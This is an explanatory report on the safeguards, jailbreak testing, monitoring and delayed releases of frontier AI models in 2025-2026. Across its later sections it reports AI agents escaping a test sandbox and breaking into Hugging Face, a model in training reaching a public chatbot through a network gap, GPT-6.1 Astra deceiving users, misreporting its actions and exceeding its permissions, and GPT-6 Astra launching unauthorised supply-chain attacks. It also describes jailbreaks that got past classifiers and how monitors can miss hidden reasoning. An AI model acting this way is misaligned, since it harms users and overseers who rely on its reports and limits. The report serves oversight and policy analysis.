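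OpenAI trained the agent to refuse all help with weapons and to give only general answers on biology that has both peaceful and harmful uses. Two monitors check every conversation, including the agent's use of outside tools. A fast classifier picks out anything about biology and passes it to a reasoning model, which decides whether the user may see the answer. OpenAI also searches conversations for people trying to make weapons, bans them and may report extreme cases to the police. OpenAI expected an attacker to need weeks or months of help, which would give the company time to notice. It was also building a trusted access programme for customers working in biodefence and the life sciences.

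OpenAI published test results for each layer:

| Layer | Result |
|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Safe answers to 87.9% of difficult prompts written by specialists |
| Biology classifier | Caught 96.0% of biology content |
| Reasoning monitor | Caught 83.8% of dangerous content in a difficult test |

If the layers failed independently, the share of the difficult prompts that led to a dangerous answer reaching the user would be:

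0.121 × (1 − 0.960 × 0.838) ≈ 0.024

This 2.4% is only a rough estimate. The true figure would be higher if requests that fool the model also tend to fool the monitor, as they may well do. It could also be lower, because OpenAI had filled the monitor's test with difficult cases, including some that an earlier version had missed. About 35% of what the monitor flagged in that test was acceptable content, and OpenAI said it was willing to tolerate these false alarms to catch more harmful content.

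The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, praised OpenAI in its *Risky Business* for acting without definitive evidence. Safeguard failures matter little if a developer can show that its model is too weak to help make a weapon. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic could still justify release that way, so the safety of these releases depended on safeguards that the companies had designed and approved themselves.

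### Commercial incentive or loosened commitments?

Before the launch of Opus 4, Kaplan told TIME, "We really don't want to impact customers." Claude was then bringing in revenue at a rate of more than $2 billion a year. Anthropic argues that its policy makes this commercial pressure a reason to work on safety, because the company loses customers if a model is ready before its safeguards are.

The dates suggest that Anthropic took its policy seriously. It published the classifier research almost four months before it released Opus 4, and after Sonnet 3.7 it decided to prepare the protections without knowing whether it would need them. If it had treated the policy as a formality, it could have argued that Opus 4 was still below the threshold.

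But a company that is losing money to a safety rule can also change the rule, a criticism the news site Obsolete made on the day of the launch in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. In 2023, Anthropic had promised to define ASL-4, the next level of protection, by the time it reached ASL-3. Obsolete reported that Anthropic's policy, updated eight days before the launch, still lacked part of what it had promised.

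Anthropic replied that the 2023 version was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. It also said the current policy did set capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete accepted this but noted that the detailed tests meant to give early warning of those thresholds were missing. The main list of changes on Anthropic's website did not clearly mention the dropped promise, although a marked-up copy linked from the same page discussed it. Anthropic also pointed out that its board must approve policy changes.

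Before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic had to rule out that the model needed ASL-4. Without the promised tests, outsiders had less to check that decision against, and no regulator checked it. The broken promise does not affect how well the classifiers worked.

Both readings can be right. The policy gave Anthropic a reason to finish the classifiers in time, and it worked in this case because they were nearly ready and cheap enough to run in a commercial product. The policy would have been harder to follow if the safeguard had been years away, and Anthropic loosened its commitment to pause when it rewrote the policy in February 2026.

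### How dangerous were the unguarded models?

The classifiers could prevent much harm only if the models themselves were dangerous. Kaplan said that in Anthropic's own trials, graded by biosecurity experts, Opus 4 helped novices significantly more than Google searches or earlier models did.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to language models raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology tasks from about 5% to over 17%. This is about a 3.4-fold increase. The paper describes the novices as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds. The models made no significant difference on one test that required long answers about virology.

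Laboratory work is harder to learn from text. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading language models. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without guidance, using a harmless virus, on tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The models included Claude Opus 4, and the researchers had the safety classifiers switched off, so the trial came close to testing what the classifiers were meant to prevent.

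| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core tasks | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |
| Researchers' assumption before the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by experts and skilled forecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Completed the cell culture task alone | 55.3% | 68.8% |

The models made no significant difference to the main outcome, and both groups did much worse than anyone had predicted. The models often gave wrong genetic sequences, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

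With only nine successes, though, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with the models did get further on average, and more people with the models than without them completed each of 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks afterwards, the researchers estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

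One of the trial's funders, the Frontier Model Forum, is an industry body that Anthropic and OpenAI helped found. The Forum and another funder, Sentinel Bio, each had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. Hong and colleagues say that the funders did not control the design, and an independent statistician assigned the participants to groups.

The trial left out some of the hardest parts of a real attempt, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. But its participants had only four hours of training in using language models, and later models are more capable. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

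Mid-2025 models therefore probably turned very few novices into competent virologists, and the classifiers on Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent probably prevented little harm in their first months. Deploying them was still reasonable because, as Kaplan pointed out, a pandemic can kill millions, so even a very small chance of one matters. A trial with 153 participants could not measure a chance that small. The classifiers also had little effect on customers and gave both companies practice before their models became more dangerous.

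Without the classifiers, Anthropic would most plausibly have delayed Opus 4 by some months, or released it under ASL-2 after more testing persuaded the company that this was safe. A delay would have done little to limit attackers, because OpenAI was already selling models that it later described as on the cusp of its own threshold.

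## Claude Fable 5: a withheld model sold with cyber misuse classifiers

Claude Mythos Preview was harder to release than Opus 4 because it was skilled at hacking. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld it from general sale and gave it only to members of Project Glasswing, a group of organisations that defend networks or maintain critical software.

Mythos models differ from Anthropic's ordinary ones less in finding software flaws than in writing exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to break in. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 gives these results with safeguards switched off:

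| Test | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducing a known flaw from a description | 78.1% | 83.1% | 83.8% |
| Progress towards a full exploit of Chrome's JavaScript engine | 40% | 69% | 78% |
| Writing a working exploit for Firefox | 8.8% | 70.8% | 88.4% |

Opus 4.8, which Anthropic already sold to the public, reproduced known flaws almost as well as the Mythos models but was a tenth as likely as Mythos 5 to write a working Firefox exploit. The Firefox test leaves out some of the browser's defences, so a real attack would be harder.

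The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found Mythos 5 about as capable as Mythos Preview. Both were more capable than GPT-5.5, the strongest fully public model it had tested. Mythos 5 took over one simulated company network from start to finish in 6 of 10 attempts. The institute concluded that the model could attack small, weakly secured company networks once it had a way in, though the simulated networks had no active defenders.

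On 9 June, Anthropic released this model under two names. It sold Fable 5, which had new classifiers, to everyone and gave Mythos 5, which lacked the cyber safeguards, to its Glasswing partners.

### How Fable 5 handles a request

Fable 5's classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers. They use Cunningham and colleagues' design that needs less compute, which combines a probe with a larger classifier. When the classifiers block a request in Anthropic's own apps, Opus 4.8 answers instead, which Anthropic calls fallback, and the app tells the user. Companies that connect their own software to Fable 5 get a refusal with a reason unless they have set up fallback.

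In July, Anthropic described how it wanted the classifiers to treat four kinds of cyber request:

| Kind of request | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many, block a large fraction |
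| Benign | Debugging, repairing known flaws | Allow |

Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that resemble harmful ones, even though they are probably harmless. It calls this the safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A larger margin catches more harmful requests and weakens some jailbreaks, because an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary may reach only the harmless material inside the margin.

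Suppose a programmer asks Fable 5 to repair a known flaw in an online shop's login page. The probe gives the request a low score, and Fable 5 answers. The programmer then asks whether an attacker could still get in. This resembles a search for a target, so the probe passes the conversation to the larger classifier. The combined score is high, so the question goes to Opus 4.8. The programmer loses little because Opus 4.8 is nearly as good at finding flaws.

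If someone asks for a program that encrypts a hospital's files and demands a ransom, the classifiers should stop Fable 5 from answering. The request then goes to Opus 4.8, which should refuse it because it has refusal training and some cyber safeguards of its own. If a jailbreak works on Opus 4.8, the attacker gets only the level of help available from a model that Anthropic was already selling.

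An attacker might instead split the job into small requests that each look harmless. Anthropic's 30-day data retention rule was meant to help it find such patterns. Since June, it has also had Claude assess many conversations for possible harm straight after answering, and store the result for later review. On Fable 5, these assessments flag 78% of the conversations that a more expensive classifier considers potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, according to Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*. These figures measure agreement between two automated systems and exclude harm that both miss.

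### Tests of the safeguards

Anthropic ran some tests itself and hired or invited outsiders to run others. These are the main results for cybersecurity in the system card:

| Tester | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Participants in a public bug bounty | About 100,000 attempts on Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | No universal jailbreak, two that worked on single tasks |
| Participants in a private bug bounty | 2,000 submissions on Fable 5 | No jailbreak |
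| UK AISI | A few hours, then about two more days, on Fable 5's final safeguards | Answers to single harmful questions, and sometimes several steps of an attack |
| Trajectory Labs | Mostly on Opus 4.8 with very similar safeguards | One Firefox exploit and some simpler tasks, no universal jailbreak |
| 10a Labs | About 20 hours trying to get ransomware | No jailbreak |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Short, mostly simple tasks, up to 400 turns each | 5% completed on Fable 5, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8 |

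Anthropic stressed in its launch announcement that over 1,000 hours of bug bounty work had produced no universal jailbreak. Most of that work was on Opus 4.8, with a similar but not identical system. Unlike real attackers, participants also couldn't fully automate their attacks or return to an earlier point in a conversation after being blocked.

UK AISI's result deserves more weight because its experts attacked the safeguards that Anthropic launched. They needed only hours to get answers to single questions about finding and exploiting flaws. When Anthropic released Fable 5, they were still testing and had not yet got the model to complete long attacks reliably. The institute warned against using the time it took to compare Fable 5 with other models, because it had to adapt its methods to longer tasks.

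Another outside partner, which Anthropic doesn't name, found that Fable 5 complied with none of the single harmful requests it received, even with 30 publicly known jailbreaks. The safeguards therefore seem strong against people who copy an attack from the internet and weaker against experts who develop a new one. Anthropic expects the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, and it relies on finding and fixing a jailbreak before anyone uses it widely.

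On the Chrome exploit test, which used no jailbreak, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after 27 turns on average.

Anthropic also reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. This average includes the many users who never ask about security or biology. If 2% of all sessions concerned biology and every one of them fell back, Fable 5 would be useless for biologists' work, but those sessions would add only two percentage points to the total.

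### The June suspension

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no quick way to check nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security, the government had never before used export controls to restrict an AI model.

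The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software flaws for them and written code showing how to exploit one. According to CNAS, officials had heard of similar results from several other companies and issued the order when Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable access. Officials attributed the finding to a "highly credible trusted partner". Anthropic called it a potential "narrow, non-universal jailbreak" and said it had received only verbal evidence.

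Anthropic then reviewed the report with Amazon and the government. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws, and that every model Anthropic tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If so, an attacker could have got what the Amazon researchers obtained from other models. But this comparison comes from Anthropic, and it doesn't cover what a more determined attacker might have obtained with the researchers' method.

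Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The new classifier also caused more false positives during ordinary coding and debugging. By its own account, Anthropic made Fable 5 less useful to programmers to block help that was already available from weaker models. It also says researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body, agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

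The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Infosecurity Magazine reported that Fable 5 returned with its added limits on 1 July, after 19 days off the market. The shutdown had also taken the model away from people who protect networks. *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) described this dilemma while the shutdown was still in force.

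### A proposed scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic and the government had disagreed about how serious the Amazon finding was, and the industry had no standard way to measure severity. In July, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale that it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below it.

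An assessor scores a jailbreak on four points:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into a working attack
- how easily an attacker could find or obtain it

The total sets a minimum level. The assessor can raise it, for example if nobody can fix the problem soon, but can't lower it. However, a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing beyond what existing tools offer stays at CJS-0, whatever its other scores.

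Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw before anyone else did would have been severe, but the same jailbreak would now score zero because every security scanner detects Log4Shell.

If weaker models could do everything the Amazon researchers got from Fable 5, their finding would also be rated CJS-0. The scale therefore incorporates the argument Anthropic made during the dispute. That argument is reasonable, since an attacker gains little from a jailbreak that only duplicates free tools. But a jailbreak's score falls whenever a competitor releases a more capable model, so the scale, like other measures of marginal risk, may not reflect a rise in total risk.

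CNAS proposes four similar criteria but wants government bodies to apply them. CAISI and the National Security Agency would reproduce each reported jailbreak and test it on models from several developers. This would have provided an independent check in June, when the claim that weaker models could do the same was based on Anthropic's tests.

Anthropic also opened a channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Researchers can use it without signing a confidentiality agreement and can publish their findings on a date agreed with the company. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* calls this much more transparent than usual, but notes that the programme doesn't pay researchers and doesn't cover biological or chemical weapons.

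### Looser safeguards since August

Anthropic soon began to narrow the blocks. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (7 August 2026) reports that Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic had since rewritten the classifier's training rules with help from outside experts, and in its tests about 85% fewer biology questions fell back to a weaker model. Users could now get help with laboratory results, symptoms and school biology. Questions about virology, toxicology and the design of molecules still went to the weaker model, by then Opus 5.

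On 1 September, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and allowed customers to use it to look for flaws in source code. Less than three months earlier, the government had restricted Fable 5 because a jailbreak made it find flaws. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports about 60% fewer cyber interventions per session for people using its programming tool, Claude Code. The classifiers still redirect requests for break-in tests, exploit writing and searches for flaws in compiled programs.

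This change fits the test results from June. Mythos 5 was only slightly better than Opus 4.8 at reproducing known flaws, so blocking searches for flaws prevented little and hampered people trying to fix their software. Mythos 5 was much better at writing exploits, which Anthropic continued to block.

The November release, Fable 5.2, cut cyber blocks by about another 60% and biology blocks by about 40%, as Help Net Security reported. Multiplying the reductions gives a rough idea of the total change since the summer:

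cyber blocks remaining = 0.40 × 0.40 = 16%

biology blocks remaining = 0.15 × 0.60 = 9%

Anthropic measured the reductions on different products, so these totals are approximate. Some blocks disappeared because the classifiers got better at recognising harmless requests, and others because Anthropic decided to allow more. The drop in blocks doesn't show whether the classifiers now miss more harmful requests. Anthropic says neither its own tests nor outside ones found a critical jailbreak for Fable 5.1.

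Lower prices and wider access also increased exposure. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic cut the price of reusing text the model has already processed by 75%, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). The company estimates that this makes typical work about 25% cheaper. It has also opened Mythos, the less restricted model, to more people. Security and life science professionals can apply for it through verification programmes, and by November any Claude Enterprise customer could use Mythos 5.2 inside Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws and tracks their repair.

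### Too many blocks, or too early a sale?

Anthropic was open about wanting to sell Fable 5 quickly. It accepted broad blocks to release the model "both safely and quickly", and later said that waiting for more precise safeguards would have delayed general access "by weeks or months". In the month before the launch, it doubled the number of people working on the safeguards by moving staff from other teams. Axios noted that Fable 5 cost twice as much as Anthropic's Opus models, so the company had a good commercial reason to hurry.

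The broad blocks made the product worse for biologists and security workers in exchange for an earlier release to everyone else, so they do not show that Anthropic gave up safety for speed. The prospect of sales also seems to have brought more people into safety work. Launching while UK AISI was still making progress on a jailbreak is harder to defend, because a few more weeks of testing might have shown whether a universal jailbreak was achievable.

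Users complained mostly about the blocks. Mint reported that the "blunt safety barriers" had angered developers and added to a debate over who should control dangerous AI capabilities. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz called the range of blocked biology questions "sometimes comically" broad, though he still thought Fable 5 was very obviously the best model available.

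The angriest reaction was to a hidden safeguard that made Fable 5 give worse answers to requests about building the most advanced AI models. Anthropic expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to the original wording quoted by Willison (2026). Willison believed this was the first time Anthropic had announced silent interventions of this kind. Dean Ball, a policy analyst quoted in *Behold Mythos!*, called the practice "shockingly hostile". Anthropic reversed it within 48 hours, and such requests now fall back openly to an Opus model.

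Anthropic said it added this safeguard because rivals might build equally dangerous models with weaker protection. But blocking competitors' work also protects Anthropic's sales, and *Behold Mythos!* compares the restriction to Microsoft forbidding the use of Windows to develop rival programs. The article nevertheless calls it reasonable to split the model into a restricted version and a guarded public one while security teams prepare for AI-assisted attacks.

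The opposite objection is that Anthropic should not have sold the capability at all. The company says that probably no one can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. Once the model is publicly sold, anyone can take their time attacking the classifiers, and a single universal jailbreak could give many people the hacking skill that Anthropic had thought too dangerous to release in April. Limiting access to vetted partners could have kept most of the benefit to defence without that risk. The June order nearly put this view into practice, although it was aimed at foreign users and the government soon accepted a better classifier instead.

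This objection is strong if a universal jailbreak is likely and attackers could use it for long before Anthropic noticed. It is weaker if equally capable public models would soon have appeared anyway. Withholding Fable 5 would also have denied its programming and research abilities to people whose work has nothing to do with hacking.

### What the public version added

Mythos Preview already existed when Fable 5 went on sale, but ordinary criminals could not use it, so the relevant comparison for them is with public models such as Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours in April, according to CNAS, and the model was still on public sale in June. An attacker who knew how to jailbreak models therefore had an easier, though less capable, target than Fable 5.

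Anthropic argues that Fable 5 gives attackers no more help with hacking than Opus 4.8, because cyber requests fall back to that model. This holds only while the classifiers work. A rough calculation can combine two of Anthropic's test results. Suppose an attacker gets past the safeguards as often as its automated attacker did, and the unguarded model then writes a Firefox exploit as often as it did in the tests:

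Fable 5: 0.05 × 88.4% ≈ 4.4%

Opus 4.8: 0.57 × 8.8% ≈ 5.0%

On these figures, Fable 5 was no more useful to the attacker than the older model sold alongside it. The first factor comes from simple tasks and might be lower for exploits, but a skilled person might also do better than Anthropic's automated attacker. If attackers had a reliable universal jailbreak for both models, the first factor would rise to 1, and Fable 5 would be ten times as useful as the older model. Nearly all the cyber risk that the public version added therefore depends on whether someone finds such a jailbreak and how long it keeps working.

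The two months of restricted access probably reduced this risk by giving defenders time to fix flaws. An engineer at Mozilla, which makes Firefox, told Anthropic that each round of work with Claude that year had left fewer and subtler bugs to find. But he said Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the discovery figures of Mythos 5.1, so many flaws evidently remained.

The added risk in biology is harder to estimate. In one exercise, six pairs, each with a biologist and an expert in language models, used Mythos 5 to plan a defence against an invented crop disease. Two of the three pairs without a plant disease specialist did better than all three pairs with one. Anthropic concluded that the model fell short of its threshold for helping to create new biological weapons, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. It rated the risk of catastrophe from such weapons as low, though higher than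 for any previous model.

Anthropic's main worry there was that a well-resourced state might steal the weights and get the model without its safeguards. That risk has existed since Anthropic trained the model, and selling Fable 5 to the public probably added little to it. But the sale gave other malicious users a new reason to attack the biology classifiers, which blocked almost every question at first and now let through many more.

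## Releases held back in 2026 because safeguards were judged too weak

If better safeguards let Anthropic sell Fable 5, weak safeguards should keep other models off the market. Five cases from 2026 in which a developer delayed or restricted a release help to test this:

| Model | Who decided | Stated reason | Length of delay | Sold meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | OpenAI, at the US government's request | Security concerns | Weeks, from June to July | GPT-5.5 |
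| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Ability to hack secure systems | About four weeks from first warning to release | GPT-5.6 |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | Deception and acting without permission | Never released; successor on sale seven weeks later | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | Possible misuse for hacking | 13 days | Older Gemini models |
| New Anthropic frontier models | Anthropic | Misuse classifiers not good enough | No end date | Fable 5.2, among others |

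### Three short delays over hacking

GPT-5.6 is the weakest example of a release held back over safeguards, because OpenAI limited it to selected partners at the government's request. The public release in July may mean that the safeguards had improved, or only that officials were satisfied. Meanwhile, GPT-5.5 stayed on sale even though UK AISI had found a universal jailbreak for it.

GPT-6 Astra is a better test because OpenAI had a written rule. Its *Preparedness Framework* forbids releasing a model with "High" capability until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. If a model reaches the next level, "Critical", OpenAI must also have such safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. A group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions.

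The rule affected Astra well before its launch. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that Astra might have Critical hacking ability. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release. It also held back its largest planned training run, and stopped many Astra workloads until it could move them to more secure systems.

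In early September, OpenAI confirmed the rating, its first at that level, and released a version of Astra that refuses advanced cyber requests. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the rating means the model could, with the right tools and access, find new flaws and work out how to attack secure systems without a person guiding each step.

A Critical rating has not kept later models off the market. On 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, both of which it rates Critical in cybersecurity, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). Sol, OpenAI's model for everyday work, costs $2 per million input tokens, a quarter of GPT-6.2 Astra's price (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). OpenAI was selling this cheap Critical model within eleven weeks of releasing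 its first Critical model. It expanded monitoring and tightened its filters for the launch. If those filters hold, this is the outcome the framework is meant to allow, but a universal jailbreak would now give a dangerous capability to far more people.

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and gave it first to vetted network defenders. BOL News' *Google restricts new Gemini AI model over misuse risks* quotes Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, as writing that safe release at this level "requires a phased approach". Google planned to strengthen the safeguards using the testers' feedback and set no date for a wider release. Kavukcuoglu's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) announced access on 13 October for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers. The consumers included subscribers to a plan costing about $20 a month, according to El Balad's *جوجل تطلق Gemini 4 Argon عالميا*.

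Thirteen days is long enough to fix specific weaknesses that testers report, but too short to learn how safeguards hold up against months of attack. Running the same jailbreak tests on the September and October versions would show how much the safeguards improved during the delay. Google was also taking part in a voluntary US government process for early access to powerful models, so the safeguards may not be the only reason for the delay.

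Google also restricted a stronger model, Gemini 4 Carbon. According to Hindustan Times' *Two weeks, a new AI frontier*, it gave Carbon to selected cybersecurity experts about two weeks after Argon's general release, with the same layers of protection as Argon. Jagran Josh's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon to Replace Argon* (2026) dates Carbon's launch to 10 November and that of a cheaper model, Hydrogen, to 12 November. On 18 November, Google launched a third model, Neon, and removed Argon from the Gemini app. The restriction on Argon had delayed its general release by less than two weeks, and Neon replaced Argon about five weeks after that release.

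### GPT-6.1 Astra and misalignment

On 28 September, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to add to ChatGPT and its programming tool, Codex, in October. In internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes gave false accounts of its actions, as Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. It also went beyond its authorized tasks without checking with the user. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points.

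These are signs of misalignment, in which a system does something its user or developer did not intend. Unlike misuse, which requires a person who wants to do harm, misalignment can cause harm even when everyone involved means well. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to make a company's website faster. The agent finds a password for a server it has no permission to use, changes the settings there, and reports that it edited only the website. A classifier that checks requests would classify this one as an ordinary programming job. Refusal training would not help either, because the model should accept the request.

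Developers therefore have to watch what the model does. Since August, OpenAI has used classifiers that examine a model's internal activity at every token and send suspicious cases to automated investigators, which review the model's actions and any available reasoning. Help Net Security reports that this adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed for the use it covers. Anthropic's misuse classifiers add less than 1%, although the two companies measured different systems. If monitoring for misalignment really requires that much more computing, developers will be more tempted to limit it.

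UK AISI's tests of the earlier GPT-6 Astra show how large the problem can be. The institute put models in simulated cybersecurity exercises and recorded how often they carried out a supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software that other people rely on. Nobody had authorised these attacks. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* gives the results:

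| Model | Runs with a completed attack |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (smaller set of tests) | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% |

In some runs, Astra attacked targets that its instructions had explicitly ruled out. The institute tested it without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and the model may have behaved differently because it detected that it was in a simulation. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how often customers would see such behaviour. But they suggest that OpenAI's more capable models had become more likely to exceed their instructions, and OpenAI still sold GPT-6 Astra.

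The fault that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra's release was closely connected to one of the model's improvements. The model was less likely to give up on a difficult task, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, and Jain said it was hard to make an agent push through obstacles while keeping it within its permissions. But customers have good reason to avoid an agent that exceeds its permissions and misreports its work, so OpenAI had a stronger commercial reason to fix this problem than to prevent misuse that mostly harms outsiders.

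OpenAI lost some weeks of sales by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. It had already released GPT-6 Astra, Sol and Luna that month, according to Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. GPT-6.1 Sol followed within days, as Schenck (2026) reported in *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon*. OpenAI also kept the base model for later versions of GPT-6, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. It planned to find the cause of the faults and use reinforcement learning to reward better behaviour. GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, between two and a half and seven weeks after GPT-6.1 Astra would have gone on sale.

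### OpenAI's three stages of review

Withholding a misaligned model from customers removes only part of the risk, because the developer's staff still run it. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* notes that the agents that attacked Hugging Face included a model OpenAI had not released. Developers also use their models to write code for later ones, so a misaligned model could sabotage research without being released.

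OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes three stages. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage.

1. In the research stage, OpenAI trains and tests the model in sandboxes, which are closed computing environments, with no live internet access. Teams of its strongest models try to break out, to show whether the barriers hold.
2. In internal deployment, employees use the model for practical work. It can reach more of the internet, the company's messages and its code, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, so the danger increases.
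3. In external deployment, OpenAI makes the model available to people and organisations outside the company.

OpenAI relies most on sandboxes and monitoring at first, when it knows least about a model's behaviour. As the model gains access to more systems, its alignment and the controls around it matter more. OpenAI also requires safety cases, which are structured arguments backed by evidence that a system is safe enough for its intended use.

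The reviews depend on what OpenAI calls monitorability, meaning how reliably monitors can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. Cheating is easier to catch when a model's written reasoning includes the plan to cheat. If training teaches a model to leave such plans out of its reasoning, it could pass a review because it has become harder to monitor.

On 20 September, a model in training, which was not GPT-6.1 Astra, used a gap in OpenAI's network settings to reach a public chatbot. Mint reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. OpenAI had said in August that its procedures called for staff to pause the activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that an alert was false. If that rule covered this run, staff stopped it about two hours late.

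OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. It has since built a control system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, IT之家 reports. The system would have made little difference in September if most of the delay came before anyone gave the order.

### Anthropic's three separate delays

On 30 November, Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), an essay that proposes AI legislation and lists steps Anthropic has taken on its own. It describes three delays, which some news reports merged:

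| What Anthropic delayed | Reason | Length |
|---|---|---|
| General release of new frontier models | Misuse classifiers below the standard it wants | Until they improve |
| Full internal use of one frontier model | More testing, stronger monitoring and controls | While that work continued |
| Pretraining of its next model | Better protection of the weights, better alignment | From November to January, at least six weeks |

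Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes the passage about classifiers but says the six-week delay applies to the latest model's release, when it applies only to pretraining. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* covers the release pause separately.

The release pause directly limits what attackers can use now, because it holds back models that are ready or nearly ready for sale. The pretraining delay affects a model that Anthropic has not yet trained, which is much further from sale and has no customers for misuse classifiers to guard against. Anthropic called the delay a precaution, not a response to an incident. The company has moved dozens of people from training and running models to security, alignment and monitoring, and is increasing the number to well over 100.

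Anthropic's release pause is the clearest of the five cases in which a developer said it held models back because its classifiers were weak. Amodei wrote that the company had "recently" begun the pause but did not name the models. Anthropic had launched Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, and both remained available.

Outsiders can check very little of this. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original pretraining date or will see when pretraining starts, and that the company alone decides when its safety work is good enough. The post also notes that Anthropic's share prospectus of 26 October had already disclosed a delay of more than a month as a risk to investors. The delay was therefore not a new concession when Amodei announced it, but the disclosure gives Anthropic's account some support because false statements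 in a prospectus carry legal penalties.

The post reports that Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% on the day of the essay. Index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise doesn't show that investors welcomed the delays, but it also gives no sign that investors thought the delays were expensive.

### The pledge Anthropic dropped in February

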